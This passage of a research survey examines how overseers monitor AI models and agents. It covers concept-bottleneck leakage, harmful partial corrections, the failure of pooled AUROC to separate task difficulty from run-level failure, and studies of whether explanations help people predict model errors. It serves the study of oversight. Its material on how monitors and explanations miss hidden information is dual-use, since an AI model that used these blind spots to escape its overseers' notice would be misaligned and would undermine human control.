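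Almudévar and colleagues add the missing penalty in their Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model. The model assigns a fixed target to each value of a concept, 3 for "true" and −3 for "false", and penalises the squared distance between the internal score and its target. This is meant to give all transparent bowls the same score, whatever the coin shows. The model also adds random noise to the scores during training, which blurs any small differences that remain.

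One test of concept leakage used images of objects with known properties. The task was to name an object's shape, and the concept vocabulary left out some properties, including the object's horizontal position. The test measured how much of the uncertainty about that position the concept scores removed, beyond what the true concepts revealed.

| Model | Uncertainty about the omitted property removed | Accuracy on shape |
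|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% |
| Standard concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% |
| Minimal bottleneck, weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% |
| Minimal bottleneck, medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% |
| Minimal bottleneck, strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% |

All the concept models identified the concepts with 100% accuracy. Two other designs, which choose the answer from rounded concepts, got the shape right 24.2% of the time, almost the same as the minimal bottleneck with the strong penalty. The named concepts therefore seem to support only about 25% accuracy, and the rest of the standard bottleneck's accuracy came from leakage. An overseer of the standard bottleneck would have seen perfect concept scores and nearly perfect answers.

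The penalty works less well on varied photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the strongest penalty reduced the leaked information only from 18.5% to 17.6%, while accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%.

Other remedies also have gaps:

- **Rounding.** This removes the coin from the arm's scores, but a rounded score can still leak through its mistakes. If the network called opaque bowls transparent only when the coin showed heads, the rounded score would carry some information about the coin. *Promises and Pitfalls* also found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together capture a surprising amount about an image of a digit.
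- **Independent training.** The decision part learns only from true values, so it never learns to read the hidden variations. The cost is accuracy when the vocabulary is incomplete.
- **A leakage penalty.** Moreau and colleagues estimate concept-task leakage during training and add its square to the loss. They target only this measure because they found that the two kinds of leakage tend to rise together. A leak split between two scores would escape the penalty.
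- **Restricted connections.** Kalampalikis and colleagues let designers specify which concepts may affect which answers. In a clothing task, for example, "T-shirt" depends directly only on "tops". This stops unrelated concepts from carrying information about T-shirts, although the score for "tops" could still carry more than it should.

### When a low leakage score misleads

*Measuring What Matters*, the June 2026 benchmark with artificial pictures of robots, calculated both leakage measures for four designs using the 12 concepts that annotators might list.

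| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concepts (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

ECBM looks almost free of leakage, but only because it doesn't use its concept scores until someone corrects one. Before that, it predicts the robot's type directly from the image, so the scores don't need to carry extra information. The table comes from a single training run, but this explanation follows from how ECBM works.

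Correcting the concepts reveals the bypass. ECBM's accuracy was 83.8% with concepts that CLIP had labelled automatically, and it fell to 66.2% after the researchers corrected at most one concept per robot.

*Measuring What Matters* also describes a more practical test. The researchers rounded each selected score to true or false, whichever the model already rated more likely, and entered the result as if it were a correction. No concept switched between true and false, so a model that used only those values should have given the same answer. With the automatically labelled concepts, this lowered the accuracy of a bottleneck built for such labels by 11.3 percentage points on the robots they selected. Entering the true values instead lowered it by 14.7 points, so most of the loss probably came from removing the extra information in the scores. ECBM lost 44.5 points with its own rounded scores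 and 43.2 with the true values, so this test detects the bypass that the leakage measures missed.

The same pattern appeared with photographs of 25 bird species. When the researchers set every concept to its true value, the accuracy of a bottleneck with automatically labelled concepts fell from 84.8% to 44.5%, while the accuracy of one with human labels rose from 39.6% to 70.6%. These figures also come from one run, but such large differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

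Some leaky models still benefited from corrections. With the seven concepts that determine a robot's type, CEM lost 16.4 points when it received its own answers but gained 18.0 when it received the true ones. The argument that not all leakage is bad starts from this observation.

### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Most real vocabularies are incomplete, so a model without leakage loses accuracy, and people rarely accept much lower accuracy in exchange for an explanation. Such a model also can't fully explain the task.

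The proposal is to separate the extra information from the part of the model that a correction changes. In the coin example, the transparency score would be plain 1 or 0, and a second, unnamed channel would carry the coin. An overseer could then correct the transparency score without erasing the coin. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The unnamed part R holds everything that the input X reveals about the answer Y beyond the true concepts C.
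- **Localisation:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). Whatever concept i adds to the other concepts is in C̄ᵢ, the part that a correction replaces, and not in the unnamed part Rᵢ or in Ĉ₋ᵢ, the representations of the other concepts.

To encourage both sufficiency and localisation, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term, L_int, to the training loss. It is the error in the final answer after every concept has been corrected to its true value and the unnamed part has been left alone. Under some assumptions, minimising L_int is provably equivalent to achieving sufficiency. There is no such proof for localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects it to follow because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a corrected concept where it already is is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere.

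The main test compared two models on the bird photographs, using 22 attributes, which are far too few to identify 200 species. One model had 500 unnamed numbers beside its 22 concept scores and was trained with L_int. The other was a strict bottleneck with independent training.

| | Strict bottleneck | Unnamed channel and L_int |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| AUROC of the concept scores | 0.939 | 0.937 |

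The leaky model also responded well to corrections, while a similar model without L_int hardly responded. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model and the strict one shared 4.31 of the five, about as many as two strict models trained from different random starting points (4.45). Without L_int, the overlap was 2.01.

This is good evidence that the leaky model used its named concepts in much the same way as the strict one, but it doesn't show that those concepts explain its answers. The leaky model identified an extra quarter of the birds correctly, and that gain must have come from information outside the 22 attributes. Five hundred small weights can also together outweigh five large ones, which a list of the top five would not show.

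Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that most claims that leakage makes models less interpretable are unfalsifiable, because researchers haven't agreed on what interpretability means. But an overseer can ask concretely whether the named concepts are enough to tell when the model will fail, and accurate scores and effective corrections don't answer that question.

### True corrections that make predictions worse

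L_int only trains a model for the case where an overseer corrects every concept, which will rarely happen. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an overseer corrects only some of them. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote this October paper, so it refines the earlier position more than it opposes it.

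They define the intervention harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

R(S) is the model's average loss after someone sets the concepts in S to their true values, and R(∅) is its average loss with no corrections. The unnamed channel stays fixed. If η(S) is above zero, the true corrections have increased the model's average loss. This harm is called "partial" when S leaves out some concepts and "endpoint" when S includes them all.

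Verghese and colleagues prove that the two conditions for benign leakage, localisation and sufficiency, don't prevent harm. Even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly, correcting a concept's score to its true value can increase the error by any amount. Their proof uses an example with two fair coins, a named concept C and a hidden factor U, each 0 or 1. The right answer is Y = C + bU, where b is greater than 1. The model's score for C is wrong with a small probability p.

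The unnamed channel stores whether U differs from the score (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't), rather than U itself. The decision part can recover U by combining the channel with the score, even when the score is wrong, because the channel was set relative to that score. If someone then corrects the score, the same calculation gives the wrong value of U.

Suppose b = 10 and C and U are both 1, so the right answer is 11. The model wrongly scores C as 0.

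| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Score for C (true value 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Unnamed channel | 1 ("U differs from the score") | 1 |
| U as the decision part infers it (true value 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction (right answer 11) | 0 + 10 × 1 = 10 | 1 + 10 × 0 = 1 |

The correction removes an error of 1 but causes an error of 10. If the score is wrong in 1% of cases, the correction raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1, even though sufficiency fails by only 0.08 bits out of 1. If mistakes are rarer, this gap is even smaller, and increasing b can make the harm arbitrarily large.

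The proof shows that such models can exist, but not that training tends to produce them. It is also a stronger objection to the two conditions than to L_int, which measures the error after the correction and so would heavily penalise this model. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that conditions on the representation can't guarantee useful corrections, because whether a correction is useful also depends on how the decision part uses the representation.

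Verghese and colleagues tested L_int on artificial tasks with five named concepts and up to 15 hidden ones, trying all 120 orders in which someone could correct the five. Without special training, the model did worse at some point in 84% of the orders than it did with no corrections. When the answer depended more on the hidden concepts, correcting all five did more harm and a larger share of the orders were harmful. L_int removed the harm after all five corrections but not the harm partway through.

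Their remedy, L_mono, penalises each step that makes things worse:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

During training, the method corrects a random set of concepts and then one more. The penalty is the amount by which that last correction raises the loss, so a rise from 0.40 to 0.55 gives a penalty of 0.15, and it is zero if the loss falls. The penalty can change the unnamed channel and the decision part but not the concept scores, because training might otherwise reduce the penalty by distorting those scores.

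On the bird photographs, they trained models on 80 vocabularies of 50 attributes each and tried 512 random orders of correction.

| | L_int only | L_int and L_mono |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with a harmful point | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest partial harm, on average | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Species identified correctly | 78.21% | 78.11% |
| Squared error of the concept scores | 0.156 | 0.146 |

The 91.2% sounds worse than it is, because an order counts as harmful if the average loss rises by any amount at any point. If the loss is the usual log loss, a rise of 0.0054 means the probability of the right species fell by about half a percent of its value. But a small average rise can still include large harm on a few images, as in the two-coin example. Models without either term had a concept error of 0.141, so the training that made corrections safer also made the scores slightly less accurate.

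The orders were random too, whereas a person would start with the scores that look wrong. Verghese and colleagues suggest testing more realistic choices.

### What a leak does to a failure description

All these measurements of leakage come from classifiers or similar one-step predictors, not from agents that act over several steps. The closest result for an agent comes from Zabounidis and colleagues' tag-playing robots. The version with an unnamed channel won fewer real games after a program corrected its concepts, which could be intervention harm, but the difference was only two wins.

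There are still good reasons to expect leaks in agents. Grupen's cooking agents learned concepts and decisions jointly, with a weight of only 0.1 on the concept loss, which leaves plenty of room for extra information. Ye and colleagues froze the concept part while the decision part learned from its scores, as in the experiment with odd and even digits. *Measuring What Matters* notes that some software has a language model answer fixed questions, with a probability for each answer, before an agent can act. This is also a concept bottleneck, and a rule that uses the probabilities could pick up leaked information that a rule using only the chosen answers would miss.

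Leakage can leave an overseer with a report in which every concept reading is correct but the cause of the failure is missing. Suppose dim light lowers the arm's score for some transparent bowls from 0.9 to 0.8, and the arm puts them on the right when they belong on the left. The light changed the hidden part of the score, and the decision part used it just as it had in training. But the record shows only "transparent: true", which is correct, so the overseer would wrongly blame the decision part or look for a missing concept.

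Correcting the score can make the diagnosis worse. If the overseer replays a failed run with the score raised from 0.8 to 1, the arm goes left and succeeds. The overseer could wrongly conclude that the arm failed because its confidence that the bowl was transparent was too low. The same correction would make the arm fail in a successful run where the bowl belongs on the right, so the overseer should test it on successful runs too.

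The overseer should therefore keep the raw scores, not just "true" or "false", and replay some failed and successful runs with every score rounded to the value the policy favoured. If the actions change more often than they do in unaltered replays, the policy is using more than the named values. If the policy has an unnamed channel, the overseer can also fix that channel at a typical value and see which actions change.

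An accurate description of the arm's failure would be: "The arm often chooses the wrong shelf in dim light. It identifies transparent bowls correctly, but its choice of shelf changes when the transparency score is rounded, so the score also carries other information." From this, the overseer learns when to expect trouble and that correct concept readings don't mean the arm is working properly.

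## Testing a description on failures it was not written from

A description can fit every failure its author read and still not help predict new ones. Suppose a language model reads five failed runs and considers 100 properties that are unrelated to failure, each true of half of all runs. Each property has a 1 in 32 chance of being true of all five failures, so about three will fit them all by luck. A description based on one of these has perfect recall on the five failures but predicts failure in new runs no better than a coin flip. Comparing the failures with five successful runs would eliminate most of the lucky properties, but a language model can consider far more than 100, so some could still remain.

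Testing on new failures alone isn't enough either. Huang and colleagues set aside a quarter of their agent failures before writing any descriptions. A language model then matched the unseen failures to descriptions, and 88.5% of the matches it made passed a second check. The descriptions therefore fit failures they weren't written from. But the test included no successful runs, so it doesn't show whether the descriptions separate failures from successes. Some of them also can't predict failure, because they become true only when the run is over. For example, by the time an overseer learns that the agent stopped without delivering its file, the agent has already failed.

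### Baselines that need no description

The simplest baseline is the task's failure rate in earlier runs. OpenVLA usually fails the task with two moka pots, so any description that happens to be true of that task will look accurate across a mix of tasks, even if it only mentions the colour of the stove.

Time elapsed is another strong baseline, because failed runs often continue until a step limit while successful ones end early. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) recorded 500 runs of a robot policy, 51 of which failed. The number of times the policy had planned its next movements by the end of a run predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.999, but this number is no use as a warning because it only becomes high when time has almost run out. The researchers also scored four warning signals using only the first five planning steps. The best signal,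 which was how much the policy's planned movements changed when they reworded the instruction, reached an AUROC of 0.60, and the others reached 0.51 to 0.52.

A fair test at a given step compares only the runs still going at that step. On this test, two of the weaker signals reached 0.70 to 0.79 by about the twelfth planning step, but few runs were left by then, and many of the successes among them were slow. A timer can also raise the alarm too late. For the policies Ahmed and colleagues studied, an alarm that went off once a run had outlasted 95% of successful runs came 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, while alarms based on their named features came 10 to 28 steps after it began.

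A description should also predict failures in new runs better than a description written for a different group of failures does on the same runs. This comparison exposes vague wording such as "the agent does not complete the work properly", which fits almost any group. Rogers and colleagues used the same control to test predictions of when a feature was active, rather than when the robot would fail.

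### A hundred pairs from two coding tasks

A task's failure rate alone can produce an impressive score. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, October 2026) illustrates this with two tasks that involve fixing the code of Django, a framework for building websites. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other only once.

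The example predictor scores each run by its task's failure rate alone, which is 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one. The 20 runs contain ten failures and ten successes, so there are 100 ways to pair a failure with a success. The AUROC counts a tie as half a correctly ranked pair.

| Failure from | Success from | Number of pairs | Which run scores as riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | The failure |
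| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | The success |

Over all the runs, AUROC is (81 + 18/2)/100 = 0.90. Within each task, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.50. The predictor identifies the harder task but can't distinguish the attempts that fail from those that succeed within a task. Its rates also include each run's own outcome, which a real predictor wouldn't have. If each run's rate were calculated from the other nine attempts at the task, AUROC over all the runs would be 0.81.

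The figure for all runs is the pooled AUROC, and the other is the within-task AUROC. They are related by

A_pool = w A_within + (1 − w) A_cross

where w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same agent and task, and A_cross is the AUROC for the remaining pairs. In the Django example, w is 0.18 and A_cross is 81/82, or about 0.988, which gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 ≈ 0.90. If one agent attempts every task the same number of times, w can't be larger than 1 divided by the number of tasks. On a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, the pooled figure therefore depends almost entirely on comparisons between tasks.

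Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed about 164,000 recorded runs from four collections, mostly by coding agents. They defined a unit as one agent attempting one task. Pooled AUROC compares pairs of failed and successful runs, and in each collection more than 99.93% of these pairs came from different units. On one collection, an oracle that scored each run by the failure rate of the same unit's other runs reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945 without seeing any of the run being scored. Published monitors that watch the run often have reported AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94.

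The oracle needs earlier attempts, but an overseer can also make a good guess about a new task. The researchers cite *Agent Psychometrics* (2026), whose predictor reached 0.841 on unseen coding tasks using only information available before the run.

### What early monitors detect within a task

The largest of the four collections contains 80,036 attempts by three Llama-3 models to fix software. The researchers trained predictors on the first few turns of each run, using features such as message length, repeated actions and error words.

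| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate only | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Anyone choosing a monitor by its pooled score would pick the one that never looks at the run.

Other early monitors did no better within tasks, generally scoring between 0.50 and 0.55. Automata, a published method that the researchers rebuilt, scored 0.507 after one turn. Probes on the hidden states of two open models averaged 0.509 and 0.513. Automata's usual checkpoint, the first quarter of each run, also let in information from the future, because its position depends on the run's final length. That length alone scored 0.614. Automata scored 0.630 at this checkpoint, but 0.566 when it read a similar, fixed number of turns.

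These results show that the early signal is weak, but they don't show that it is absent. On one of the open models, the probe test had enough data to rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55, but not one of 0.53. The signal grows as runs continue. Among runs that all lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after the first turn to 0.598 after the tenth, so the increase didn't come from short runs dropping out.

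Failures were also easier to detect in weaker agents. Across 17 models working as general assistants, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The per-model figures are rough because this collection has only about 59 usable pairs per model on average. If the pattern holds, monitors will perform better in tests on small models than on the agents people most want to use.

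A month earlier, Bulut (2026) had found the same gap in language models solving mathematics problems, reported in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*. Bulut rebuilt a published probe on a public collection with 256 attempts at each of 128 problems. After four tokens, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but it scored 0.496 within the 22 problems that had enough of both outcomes. Many earlier studies had recorded one attempt per problem, which makes w 0, so no pooled score can by itself show that a probe detects anything about the attempt.

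A second probe, which Bulut trained to ignore differences between problems, did find a small signal. Most of it came from three problems on which the model rarely failed. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered without reasoning first. A person could describe that failure and check for it during a run.

### Whether stopping a run early pays

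A monitor can be better than chance and still be too inaccurate to act on. To find out how accurate it would have to be, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs with simulated monitors of varying accuracy and counted how many different tasks the agent solved within a fixed token budget. The monitors could stop a run after five turns, which freed the remaining tokens for another attempt.

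Stopping runs helped only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. On another collection, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. With the real monitor, the number of solved tasks fell by 0.6 to 4.2 out of 250, which is within the margin of error.

These thresholds apply to stopping a run to save tokens, where a false alarm can throw away a success. An overseer who only pauses the agent and reads its last few steps loses much less from a false alarm, so a weaker signal could be useful. A weaker signal might also be enough if the failure would be dangerous, such as deleting a customer's data.

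Waiting longer before raising an alarm may also help. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) reports that stopping and restarting coding runs saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens. Its system raises no alarms in the first 20 steps, and its training data includes pairs of successful and failed runs from the same task.

### Aborting runs from hidden states

Early stopping looks much more promising in *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, July 2026), which used linear probes to stop small language-model agents in two environments. In TextCraft the agent crafts items from recipes, and in WebShop it looks for a product that matches a request. After each of the first six rounds, a probe predicts the risk of failure from the agent's hidden state, and a gate stops the run if that risk is above a threshold.

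The user chooses what share of the runs that would have succeeded must pass all the gates. Setting each gate separately wouldn't guarantee that share, because two gates that each let through 98% of these runs let through 98% together if they stop the same ones, but only 96% if they stop different ones. The method therefore searches for the combination of thresholds that saves the most tokens while meeting the overall target.

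On TextCraft, the probes for two of the three models had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 after the first round. On WebShop, the AUROC for one model rose from 0.591 after the first round to 0.896 after the third.

| Best result in each environment | Tokens saved, 90% of successes kept | Tokens saved, 95% of successes kept |
|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| WebShop | 54.9% | 41.5% |

The percentages of successes are targets, which the method met closely on average.

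All these AUROCs are pooled across tasks. Ruan and colleagues tested each probe only on tasks it hadn't seen in training, so the probe couldn't rely on memorising particular tasks, but it could still recognise a hard one. TextCraft had 100 tasks with eight runs each and WebShop had 200 tasks with four, so after the first round at most 1% of the TextCraft pairs and 0.5% of the WebShop pairs can come from the same task.

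The token savings don't settle the question either. In the Django example, stopping every attempt at the hard task would mean the agent never solves it, but would still keep nine of the ten successes, which meets a 90% target exactly. This rule would need no information about individual runs, and it would save about half the tokens if every run used the same number.

Some evidence suggests the probes detect more than difficulty. The request on WebShop is the same in every round, so the rise from 0.591 to 0.896 must come from something that happened later. That could be a mistake by the agent, but it could also be poor search results that show how hard the task is. The probes also saved more tokens than a monitor that used only the agent's behaviour, such as output length and the number of error messages. Neither comparison includes a predictor that knows only the task. Ruan and colleagues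 recorded several attempts at every task, so they could calculate within-task AUROCs from their existing runs.

### Choosing what to delegate and when to step in

The description "the agent fails on tasks that need a saved file" can help an overseer decide which tasks to delegate before a run begins. "This run has stopped checking its work" is useful only during a run, when the overseer has to decide whether to step in. A single pooled score can make either description look good for the wrong reason.

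The description about saved files is equally true of every attempt at a task, so its within-task AUROC is exactly 0.5. That score doesn't count against the description. The test should instead compare tasks that differ in little except whether they need a file. Sibling tasks alone can't provide this comparison, because they would all need one.

For example, someone could write 20 questions in two versions, one asking for the answer in a file and the other in the reply. With five attempts at each version, the agent might fail 45 of the 100 runs that need a file and 20 of the 100 that don't. If the difference appears across most of the questions, having to save a file probably causes failures. The description is most useful for new tasks, because a familiar task's failure rate already includes any failures caused by trouble with files.

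One model's success rates can help choose tasks for another. In one of the replays by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, a policy that used another model's success rates solved 162 tasks with 2 million tokens, while taking the tasks in turn solved 53. Part of the gain probably came from knowing in advance how many tokens each task used on average. On a different collection of tasks, success rates from another setting led to worse choices than having none, so a description that works for one agent needs to be tested again on the next.

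The test for "this run has stopped checking its work" needs several attempts at the same task. Someone who doesn't know the outcomes should read every run that is still going at a fixed step, say step 20, and mark whether the description is true so far. Suppose ten attempts are still going, of which four later fail and six succeed. If the description is true of three of the failures and two of the successes, the 24 pairs divide as follows:

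- In 3 × 4 = 12 pairs, it is true only of the failure.
- In 1 × 2 = 2 pairs, it is true only of the success.
- The other 10 pairs are ties.

The within-task AUROC is (12 + 10/2)/24, or about 0.71. Ten attempts at one task are far too little evidence, so the overseer would need to repeat this over many tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Tasks that the agent always solves or always fails provide no pairs, and they made up 59% to 78% of units in the collections above.

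Intervening in runs that match a description may not help, even if the description predicts failures well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that an accurate critic could still lower an agent's success rate by disrupting runs that would have succeeded. The overseer should therefore intervene in a random half of the matching runs, for instance by telling the agent to check its work, and compare the two halves' success rates.

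Some descriptions can guide both decisions. An overseer can use "The task needs a file, and the agent has finished its calculation without creating one" to identify a risky type of task and to know what to look for during the run. The overseer would test the first part by comparing tasks that need a file with tasks that don't, and the second by comparing attempts at the same task.

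## Whether descriptions help people predict failures

An overseer has to read a failure description, remember it, recognise when it applies and act on it. Studies of how well people do this measure four different outcomes, and a description can score well on one and badly on another. The table gives a question to test each outcome, using the example of a robot arm that drops transparent bowls.

| Outcome | Question for the participant |
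|---|---|
| Liking | How clear and helpful is this description? |
| Agreement | Does the description fit the failure in this recording? |
| Repair | What went wrong here, and what would fix it? |
| Prediction | Here is a new bowl. Will the arm drop it? |

ProbeAgent's annotators, for example, measured agreement. Simulatability is how well a person can predict what a model will do on a new input, so it belongs in the last row. Most studies of simulatability use classifiers, which give one answer per input, rather than agents.

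### Predicting a model's next answer

People can easily score well on a simulatability test without understanding how the model behaves. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, a participant who ignores the explanation and always gives the correct answer will match the classifier on 90% of inputs but predict none of its failures. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this by choosing test inputs so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. They also kept the explained examples separate from the test inputs, because an explanation of a test input often reveals the classifier's output.

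The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One classifier classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a few facts about a person to classify whether they earned over $50,000 a year. Participants studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs and predicted its outputs for up to 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In a second test, they saw an input with the classifier's output and predicted its output for an edited version of that input.

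Without explanations, participants were right 62.7% of the time on the reviews and 70.7% on the incomes. Two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped in at least one case. LIME, which lists how strongly each feature influenced the answer, raised participants' accuracy on the incomes by 11.3 percentage points. Prototype explanations, which show a similar known case, raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points.

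Even these gains are uncertain. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and about one would pass their 5% threshold by chance even if the explanations had no effect. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may also have helped. But the margins of error were about ten points either way, so the study could have missed moderate benefits.

One example uses Anchor, a method that explains an answer with a condition that is usually enough to produce it. For a positive film review, the condition was the word "bittersweet". When an edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, the classifier's answer became negative. The condition didn't cover sentences without "bittersweet", so it couldn't help anyone predict the change. Across all the methods, 7 of 13 predictions for the edited sentence were right. Similarly, an overseer can't tell from a failure description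 such as "the arm fails when the object is transparent" how often the arm fails on opaque objects.

People also struggle to predict very simple models. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked 173 online participants to guess whether a classifier would call a hotel review genuine or fake. One classifier added up a weight for each word. Participants who saw these weights as highlights after each guess were right 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who saw only the classifier's answer. When the classifier was BERT, a neural network, the control group was right 57.1% of the time and the four groups with explanations were right 55.7% to 60.5% of the time. None of these differences was statistically significant.

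The result is more discouraging than Hase and Bansal's because these participants could also edit the training reviews and watch the classifier's answer change. However, the accuracy figures include guesses that participants made before seeing any explanation, so the figures would understate any improvement.

Explanations helped much more when the classifier followed one simple rule. In Colin and colleagues' heat map experiments, about 240 people worked on each task. They studied five images at a time and then predicted the classifier's answers on seven new ones without maps. After three rounds, people who had seen no maps were right 62.9% of the time about the classifier that used snow to tell huskies from wolves, while those who had seen the most helpful kind of map were right 84.1% of the time. On the task with two families of leaves, the best group in the last round scored about eight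 percentage points higher than the group without maps, and on the fox task no map reliably helped.

Colin and colleagues found that saliency maps that scored better on a standard test of faithfulness to the classifier were not more useful to people. Once someone has noticed that a classifier relies on snow, they can check for snow in any new photograph. A short failure description could plausibly help in the same way, although the study did not test written descriptions.

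Another problem with explanations written in concepts is that people often misjudge which concepts are present. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* measured this and also found that an explanation's content depends strongly on the labelled images used to produce it. Two people studying the same model could therefore learn different rules if their explanations were based on different images.

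### Changing an answer without being able to predict it

After each guess, participants in Arora and colleagues' study edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence in its answer. They had to keep the reviewer's opinion of the hotel the same. The table shows how often their edits reversed BERT's answer in the test phase, when they no longer had explanations.

| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Answers reversed by editing |
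|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a simple copy of BERT | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| The same weights, plus the 20 strongest words for each answer | 55.7% | 31.6% |

The last group reversed more than twice as many answers as the control group but guessed no better. A person can reverse an answer by knowing a few words that push it one way, but has to weigh all the words in the review together to predict it. Similarly, an overseer could know that closing a blind often helps the robot arm but still be unable to tell whether the next run will fail.

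The most effective aid was a list of words that described the classifier as a whole, whereas LIME explained one answer at a time. This result is mildly encouraging for failure descriptions, which are also general statements.

### Descriptions that fit the examples but are wrong

Some tools group a model's errors and leave people to describe what the errors in each group have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether these descriptions were true. Their 15 participants were computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs of an object such as a giraffe or broccoli, with the model's errors marked, and described where the model did worse than usual. Two tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, produced some of the groups, and the others were random samples of errors.

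The researchers then looked for up to 40 photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy on that kind of object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the group | Photographs matching the description, out of 20 | Correct descriptions |
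|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Only the difference in correctness between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Participants found the groups from both tools easier to describe, but the easy descriptions were often wrong. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a tool's group were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the tools' groups. So for these tools, how well a description fitted the 20 photographs did not help predict whether it would hold more widely.

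The likely reason is that the tools look for errors. Suppose a network misses the broccoli in 15 of 100 photographs of broccoli on pizza, and a tool groups those 15 with five of the successes. The description "broccoli on pizza" fits all 20 photographs, so a reader may expect the network to fail on such pictures, even though it is right on 85% of them. Seeing more of the successes would correct that expectation.

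Descriptions also depended on who wrote them. Three participants saw each group, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the tools' groups and all different for 30%.

This study comes closer to failure prediction than most because each description states where errors will be common. It doesn't test whether people could use a description to predict failure on a single new photograph. The photographs used to check the descriptions came from the same collection as the groups, so some may have appeared in both, which would make the descriptions look slightly better than they are.

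### Confidence and ratings

The best evidence on agents comes from Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards, so that one learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive and one to lose a life quickly. One hundred online participants saw a game screen with an explanation and picked the agent's goal from the four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation.

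| Explanation | Correct goal | Correct when "very confident" | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Heat map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the video, but they did little better than guessing when they had the sentence. When they were very confident in an answer based on it, they were right only about one time in five.

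For an overseer, the most important agent is the one trained to lose a life, because its goal was the opposite of what a player would want. People who saw its heat maps most often thought it was trying to eat dots. With reward forecasts, people identified it 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only agent that predicted negative rewards. With videos, people identified it 45% of the time.

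The video was a recording of the agent's behaviour, so its success supports giving overseers recordings as well as descriptions. The study had no group that saw only the game screen, so we can't tell how much each explanation added. Recognising an agent's goal is also different from predicting when the agent will fail at it.

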